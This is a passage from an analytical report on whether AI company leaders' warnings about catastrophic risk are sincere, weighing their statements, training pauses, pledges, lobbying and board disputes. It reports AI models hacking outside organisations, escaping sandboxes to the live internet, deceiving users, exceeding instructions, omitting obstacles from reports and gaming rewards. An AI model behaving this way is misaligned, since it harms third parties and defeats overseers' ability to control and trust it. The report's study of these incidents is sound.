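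The others had interests too. Musk sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, and a slowdown by the leaders would give xAI time to catch up. Zuckerberg's position left Meta free to develop at any speed it chose. Even the delay of Muse is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, since he called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us". Amodei's dismissal of the 2023 pause also suited Anthropic, which had kept building.

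On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year, given concerns about safety. A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had told employees that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. If OpenAI was already planning on 2027, Altman gave up very little by advising against an earlier listing.

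A few statements are harder to explain by self-interest. Altman's remark about antitrust law removed a convenient excuse for doing nothing. In the September essay, Amodei conceded that however long Anthropic's risk reports were, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A company that wanted rivals and regulators to rely on its reports would be unlikely to volunteer this limitation.

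Amodei's November essay is also evidence against the theory that he wants rules to protect Anthropic. He argued that American states should remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. His positions are better evidence of sincerity than another warning about danger, though they aren't conclusive, because large companies can afford lawsuits better than small ones.

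### How the Future of Life Institute grades disclosure

A rival could also compare how much each company tells the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, regularly publishes an index in which outside experts grade AI companies. The July 2025 edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), included an indicator on transparency about extreme risks. Its experts found a "striking lack of commitment" to many areas of safety, especially preventing the loss of control of AI. In the next edition, that December, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025).

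For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, which the Institute groups into six domains. The closest domain to risk communication is information sharing, which combines ten indicators. These are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) for the five American companies:

| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety | Overall |
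| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | F |

The three companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement do best in every column. This gives some support to the view that their warnings reflect real differences in concern. Musk is the obvious exception, since he has warned about extinction for longer than any of the others and his company has the worst grades. A rival that judged xAI by its founder's speeches would expect far more caution than the experts found. (xAI did not answer the Institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so its grades may partly reflect silence.)

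Anthropic was open enough to earn a B+, but the experts still judged that it had no adequate plan for the dangers it describes. The experts also criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause while publicly calling for a pause. The Institute itself called for a pause in the open letter it published in 2023. Its grades measure how much a company discloses, so a company could earn a good grade by publishing a great deal about dangers its leaders privately consider remote.

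### What a prediction would have to show

Critics can attribute each of Altman's changes of tone to OpenAI's interests at the time, while people who think he is sincere can reply that the early models reassured him and the later ones frightened him. Since both sides can explain nearly everything in this record in hindsight, each would have to say in advance what it expects in order to settle the disagreement.

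Amodei's warning about botnets is specific enough to check, since its window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027. An outside assessor could give agents a simulated network and see whether they can seize it and keep control. Amodei assumed that capabilities would keep accelerating, so the test would have to account for any slowdown, which might explain why no such swarm appeared. A correct forecast would mainly show that he understands the technology, since someone who was warning insincerely could have made the same forecast with the help of good engineers.

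A better prediction would be about how a leader's public warnings will change after an event that alters the company's interests but not the evidence of danger. Each side would write down its prediction beforehand. Anthropic's share sale is a natural candidate. If the warnings were marketing for the sale, they should fade once it is over, even if serious incidents continue, whereas if Amodei means them, they should continue until the evidence improves. Losing the lead to a rival would be another good test, because a company that wanted a slowdown only to keep its lead should then stop asking for limits that also bind itself. People who don't know the speaker or the date should rate how alarmed each statement is, so that neither side can reinterpret the statements afterwards. One company's behaviour after one event could still be chance, but rivals would have good reason to believe the warnings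 if several leaders' statements followed the evidence even when this went against their interests.

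## Whether companies' conduct reveals what they believe

Rivals who distrust a company's statements about risk can look at its conduct. Every leading AI company keeps building, but its leaders may still be afraid, though many people conclude otherwise. Whether a company should stop depends on how much danger it would remove by stopping, which may be a small part of the danger it sees.

Suppose continuing is worth $2 billion to each of three companies, and each would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. Each should then stop alone only if doing so would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points.

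| Company | Chance of disaster if it continues | Chance if it alone stops | Danger it would remove | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimist | 20% | 19% | 1 point | Continues |
| Optimist | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point | Continues |
| Front-runner | 3% | 0% | 3 points | Stops |

The front-runner's estimate of the danger is less than a sixth of the pessimist's. However, the front-runner thinks only its own system is advanced enough to cause a disaster, while the pessimist expects nearly all the danger to come from its competitors. An observer who saw the front-runner stop and the pessimist carry on would probably conclude that the front-runner thought the danger was greater.

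Racing reveals how the pessimist weighs one percentage point of risk, and critics may condemn the pessimist for that alone. If the disaster is human extinction, one point is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Every company can reply that less careful rivals would take its place if it stopped, but outsiders can hardly check whether this is true.

Racing, though, is very weak evidence of how much danger a company sees. Suppose 90% of worried companies and all unworried ones would keep building. A rival that initially saw a 50% chance that a company was worried should lower that estimate only to 47% after seeing it keep building.

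A rival might learn more from a company's more selective acts. The rival can ask whether a less worried company would have done the same, what the first company gave up by acting, and whether it acted before or after outside pressure.

### What the companies held back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. Both then held back some reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI and Meta also delayed products.

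| What the company held back | When | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Training resumed, and the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking skills | From September | Testers got access first, with other defenders to follow |
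| OpenAI: RL and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work resumed without live internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September, before an October release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Meta: its Muse model | "Several months" | Unclear from Mark Zuckerberg's account |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level could, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and said Astra would be available soon. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026)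 reports that in late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rates Critical, to ordinary paying subscribers, with the same protections as Astra.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found, then resumed training.

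OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back. OpenAI released a replacement less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. In a system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that the replacement was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That comparison leaves out the shelved model, so it doesn't show how much the replacement improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

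### What the pauses say about the companies' beliefs

A company with no fear of a wider catastrophe would have done much of this anyway. Its software had attacked strangers, and another attack could bring lawsuits and angry customers. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Even when OpenAI paused work on Astra, it was partly following its own rules. Its framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, as Help Net Security explains. Still, OpenAI applied the rule merely because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and a company looking for an excuse to continue could have waited for firmer evidence.

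OpenAI's delay of its largest RL run is harder to explain as a pause to fix insecure sandboxes. The company said it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models would behave as intended, before going ahead. If it had been worried only about the sandboxes, it could have restarted once it had fixed them. The run did restart within weeks, though, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported during the slowdown that OpenAI would eventually release Astra.

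Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's new requirements slow its releases. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol between September and mid-November, so a competitor watching its products would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Its two general training pauses total 25 days, whereas Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

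Meta's delay was apparently longer, but Zuckerberg said its purpose was "safety and security", which could mean anything from preventing a catastrophe to fixing ordinary bugs. The delay could have cost Meta a lot if Muse would have sold well in the meantime, or very little if Muse wasn't ready.

Most of these steps followed public embarrassment. By August, American lawmakers were calling for new measures. A news report on Representative Ted Lieu's office website explained one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. But no government is known to have ordered the pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

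Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had already acted before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments, the practice tasks on which models train, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Because these steps weren't a response to the incidents, they are better evidence of concern than the later pause, although a less worried company would also want training tasks that work and models that are protected from theft.

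The companies announced most of this late. OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, and Anthropic disclosed its own when most of the training had resumed. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to match a pause could not have done so in time. The delay counts slightly in the companies' favour, though, since a company that paused only for show would have announced the pause on the first day.

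Anthropic also allowed at least one misleading impression. On 19 August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks. It later conceded in its assessment of the incidents that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. In August, then, Anthropic's actions were better evidence of its concern than its statements to reporters.

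### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in this version the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

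Anticipating criticism, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on risks, but none emerged. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

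This is the pessimist's reasoning. A company could drop the pledge because of it while becoming more worried, but the same argument would also be convenient for a company that had stopped worrying. The rewrite therefore shows little about how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is. It does show what Anthropic expected of its rivals, and from it they could learn that Anthropic would not necessarily stop if they continued.

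The change hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat but restored its freedom to keep competing. It came months before the summer's incidents, when the main outside pressure was from competitors. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop when rivals were racing ahead, which is when such a promise matters most. The promise was always weaker than it sounded, because the company had kept the right to revise the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

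The two companies' later pauses show that a rule requiring a company to pause gives rivals more reason to expect it, but makes the pause weaker evidence of the company's beliefs at the time. OpenAI still had a rule requiring it to halt some work when it paused. Anthropic no longer had its old pledge when it paused some training that summer, so its pause was stronger evidence of what it thought but gave rivals less reason to expect another.

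### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It described the team's work as aligning superintelligent systems with human intent. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had become secondary to products. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to a fifth and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right, that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it.

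The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new one. The promise also required no immediate sacrifice. It probably helped OpenAI recruit safety researchers, and it came two months after Altman's Senate testimony, when governments were already discussing regulation. A company less worried about AI risk could therefore easily have made the same promise.

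OpenAI's reported failure to keep its pledge of computing power for alignment is more revealing than the pledge. OpenAI chose the figure, and it could have devoted the computing power to alignment without any rival's cooperation. If the reports are right, its managers valued other uses of the chips more. That is good evidence about their priorities in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show that they thought the danger was small. They may have expected strong AI to arrive later, or doubted that this team could use so much computing power well.

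### Lobbying and the charge of inconsistency

ControlAI compares Altman's and Amodei's warnings with their companies' lobbying. It accuses Anthropic of opposing enforcement of safety standards in California and of wanting companies to face fines only after a catastrophe. It accuses OpenAI of publicly asking for regulation while lobbying the European Union for less of it. Its list gives valuations of $18.4 billion for Anthropic and $80 billion for OpenAI, which predate the companies' recent growth, so the accusations mostly concern an earlier period.

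The California charges are about SB 1047, the 2024 safety bill. Anthropic did ask lawmakers that July to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. ControlAI doesn't mention that the legislature then weakened the bill in several of the ways Anthropic wanted, or that in August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed even the weaker version. It argued that the federal government should regulate risks to national security, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the bill would have large developers do only what they had already promised. Newsom vetoed the bill.

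The companies split again over SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to similar federal or European arrangements.

*Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. Its statement to the officials doesn't contradict its support for regulation in general, but OpenAI had argued for lighter duties on its own product.

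Opposing a bill is cheap, and an unworried company would do it to save money. A worried company might also oppose a bill that it thought badly designed, so the changes it asks for are more informative than its final position. Anthropic's request to limit enforcement before harm sits badly with its warnings, because fines after an extinction would be useless. Its eventual support for a bill that would have bound it counts in its favour, as does its endorsement of SB 53. (These are modest sacrifices, since Anthropic already published a safety framework.)

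ControlAI also says that Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art and then boasted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". Anthropic did write the quoted words in 2024, but the promise is harder to document. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and gave this as a reason for not publishing some research. The same statement also argued that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models. The boast contradicts the spirit of Anthropic's wish not to speed up progress, but it is less clear that it broke a promise.

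### Contracts for computing power

Long contracts show what a company expects to need. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, disclosed agreements to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI into 2029. The SpaceXAI agreement will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. If the Amazon spending is spread evenly, the two agreements come to about $4 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, though it was growing very quickly. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

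A company that saw no danger would sign such computing contracts to serve its customers and train better models. A company that is pessimistic about the risks would sign them too, because it expects to stay in the race. Anthropic could also use the computers for customers and safety research during a slowdown in training, so the contracts don't prove that it expects no slowdown. Competition for scarce chips is the only outside pressure that explains them.

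Spending commitments make it more expensive to stop. Suppose the front-runner in the first example has a contract that would leave it paying $1.5 billion for idle computers if it stopped. Stopping would then cost it $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion, which is more than the $3 billion it gains by removing three points of danger. It would now carry on, although its beliefs about the danger hadn't changed. The more a company has committed to spend, the less a rival can learn from its decision to continue.

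### Conduct that would separate the explanations

The pessimist and the optimist would both refuse to stop alone, so a refusal doesn't show which one a company is. They should respond differently to a proposal that all the companies stop. Suppose a general stop would cut the pessimist's risk estimate from 20% to 2% and the optimist's from 1.5% to 0.1%, and would again cost each of them $2 billion. The reduction in risk is worth $18 billion to the pessimist but only $1.4 billion to the optimist, so the pessimist should sign a binding pledge to stop if named rivals do the same, while the optimist should decline.

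The company would have to sign before it knew whether its rivals would accept, and they would have to be fairly likely to do so. The optimist expects to lose $300 million by signing if the chance that they accept is 50%, but only $6 million if it is 1%, which good publicity could easily repay. Someone outside the company would also have to enforce a penalty for breaking the pledge, and the penalty would have to be larger than what the company could gain by breaking it. Even then, a company in the lead might sign to stay there, so the pledge would be more convincing from a company about to overtake the leader.

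A company could take several steps on its own. It could announce its next pause on the day it begins, with conditions for restarting that an embedded evaluator can check. It could hold back a model that customers want and that has caused no incident, only because it can't yet show that more capable successors would be controllable. It could have an outsider confirm each year how much of its computing power goes to alignment research, which nobody could do for the computing power OpenAI promised in 2023. It could negotiate the right to cut how much computing power it buys if the industry agrees to slow down. A company that expected no slowdown, or didn't want one, would have little reason to pay for that clause.

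## Whose judgment counts as the company's

A company's executives, safety researchers and directors each form their own estimate of the danger, although this report has so far treated each company as a single actor with one estimate. The company may therefore have no overall judgment that a rival could learn, even if everyone inside it were honest.

### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose three bodies in a company are deciding whether to withhold a new model. They agree that the company should withhold it if it is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, but they disagree about the facts.

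| Body | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Withhold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | Yes | No | No |
| Safety team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each body reasons correctly from its own views, but the majority views contradict each other. A majority accepts each of the two reasons for withholding the model, yet a majority also wants to release it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects one of these three points, so all three vote against buying the guard.

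A rival that learned only the majority's answers to the two factual questions would expect the company to withhold the model. When the company released it, the rival would probably conclude that the company had lied about its fears or was reckless.

Other procedures share this problem with majority voting. List and Pettit considered procedures that accept any combination of members' views, provided each member's views are consistent, and that give every member equal weight and treat every question alike. They proved that no such procedure can guarantee group judgments that answer every question, contain no contradictions and include everything that follows from them. A company therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements.

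The company could give one body authority over the rest. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly give their directors this authority, subject to a possible shareholder revolt. The company could also have the bodies vote only on the factual questions and deduce the decision from the results. It would then withhold the model, although two of the three bodies want to release it. Or it could adopt only views with overwhelming support. With three linked questions, ruling out contradictions requires a threshold above two-thirds. Here that means all three bodies must agree, so the company would have no view on any of the questions.

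The dilemma disappears if members differ only in how worried they are. According to List and Pettit, majority voting is safe if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. The majority's views are then those of the person in the middle. The three bodies in the table can't be lined up this way, because the leadership and the board both want to release the model, but for opposite reasons. To change their minds, a rival would have to show the leadership that the safeguards fail and the board that the model is dangerous.

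### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman sat on the board with president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

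Much of what outsiders now know about the decision comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). At the trial, which began in April 2026, Toner testified that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She said the dismissal began with Sutskever sharing his concerns and rested on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than any single act.

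Sutskever had described his part under oath the previous October. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

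In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. Under questioning, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was second-hand. If a founder on the company's board of directors could be wrong about what he knew of a safety review, a competitor has little hope of working it out from outside.

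The crisis is weak evidence that the directors and Altman disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. 93.5 The Lloyd reported Sutskever's testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AI. But in March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The main issue was probably whether the directors could rely on what Altman told them.

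They had also quarrelled about CSET's paper on costly signals, which Toner had co-authored in October 2023. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her because the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise Anthropic while American regulators were investigating OpenAI. Sutskever testified that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and he supported the idea at least once. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman. A director's public criticism of her own company is unusually informative, but this episode suggests why it is rare.

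After the dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he didn't agree in this case. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city".

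Altman returned after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, although Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been considering his concerns for about a year.

The board had formal authority to judge for OpenAI, but its decision held only until the staff and the main investor objected. The employees' threat to quit is not reliable evidence of their views on AI risk, because they stood to lose their jobs and a planned sale of their shares, and because Sutskever himself signed their letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

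The court record has its own bias because lawyers chose the questions. Musk's side wanted to discredit Altman, while OpenAI's side wanted to discredit the directors and asked Sutskever about Toner's indirect links to Anthropic's founders. Neither side had much reason to ask how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was.

### What letters and resignations reveal

Staff who are worried about risk can speak out even if they have no vote, but OpenAI discouraged this until 2024. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company released most former employees from the promise.

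In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding a "right to warn". They asked companies to drop agreements that stop people from speaking about risks, allow open criticism, support anonymous reporting and not retaliate against people who raise concerns, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies*. A critic at Northwestern University complained in CASMI's *The Open Letter* that the signatories wrote about legal agreements instead of the dangers themselves. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how large they thought the dangers were, but good evidence that outsiders could infer little from former employees' silence at the time. As in Dye's model of disclosure, outsiders couldn't tell people who had nothing to report from people who couldn't speak.

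The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had far more signatories. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 by early August, and it later reached 1,386.

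Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary. As with the 2023 statement on extinction, a person who thought a catastrophe unlikely could sign sincerely. The letter is also weak evidence of staff opinion as distinct from the company line, because Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aims in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

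The number of signatures also doesn't show how many employees are worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees and 20% of them are very worried. If 30% of the very worried employees and 3% of the others sign a letter, the letter gets 420 signatures. If the chief executive signs first, 60% of the very worried employees might feel safe enough to sign. With 3% of the others still signing, the letter would then get 420 signatures even if only about 9% of the staff were very worried.

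Such letters may be more useful for telling employees what their counterparts elsewhere think. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one urging limits on military uses of AI. They wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A public list of names helps create the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires, at least about who supports a demand.

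Employees give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Because he gave up that money, his departure is strong evidence of what he believed. It is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's judgment, since thousands of others there could have resigned and didn't. Some of those who stayed probably saw little danger, while others may have thought they could do more good inside.

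Resignations also change the mix of views among the staff who remain. If 40 of 100 safety researchers are very worried and half of those 40 resign, the worried share of the team falls from 40% to 25%. A survey taken afterwards would suggest growing confidence, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Who signs off on a model

Companies deal with internal disagreement mainly by giving a few people authority. The table shows the arrangements they describe in their own policies. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, these policies are the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks.

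| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Specialist teams, then an internal team of critics | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | The board of directors |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of staff | Company leaders | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Its safety researchers | Internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google | Google's management |

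OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the release of models and can delay one until the company has dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI gave it that power in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. A rival can't tell how freely the committee would use this formal veto, partly because OpenAI's directors in 2023 also had the formal power they needed.

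Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less involved in individual decisions. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the directors but don't approve models, so the trust affects who will judge future risks more than how any particular model's risks are judged. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

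### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes in unusual detail how individual opinions became an official conclusion. The company had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold that triggers extra safety requirements. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

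Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, "with over 50% probability". Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be such a replacement.

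Checking puzzling answers was sensible, but Anthropic doesn't report checking the eleven people who said no, and checking only the yeses can only lower the count. Suppose that four of 16 people would say yes and twelve would say no if they all understood the question. If a quarter of each group misreads it and gives the opposite answer, the survey records six yeses, three of them mistaken. Following up only on the yeses leaves three. That is closer than six to the true figure of four, but it is too low because one person who should have said yes is still counted as a no.

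People may also change their answers because a colleague asks them to explain themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" and noted that only 11 of the 16 had initially given a strong signal. The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all said no unprompted, up to about a fifth of the technical staff could have disagreed.

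In Anthropic's favour, it published the original answers, which made these criticisms possible. It also deliberately included people who weren't heavy users of the model, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it prepared the report on the risk of sabotage by the model that crossing the threshold would have required. The survey therefore made less practical difference than its role in the official conclusion suggests.

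Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened before, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. It considered the answers consistent with the model being unable to replace such an employee. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos The System Card*, objected that they are also consistent with the model being able to.

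The survey didn't settle the matter for Mythos. The main reason Anthropic gave was that the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers in daily work. This was a "qualitative judgment" by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to others. When rivals read that "we" had reached a conclusion, they were learning what one well-informed person thought.

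### Whose belief a rival should care about

If a rival wants to predict what a company will do, the beliefs of whoever controls the decision matter most. At Anthropic, that would be the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But these people also have the strongest reasons to distort what they say. Legal control also may not give someone actual control, as OpenAI's directors found. And a company's leaders can change during an agreement, as in the type shift problem described earlier.

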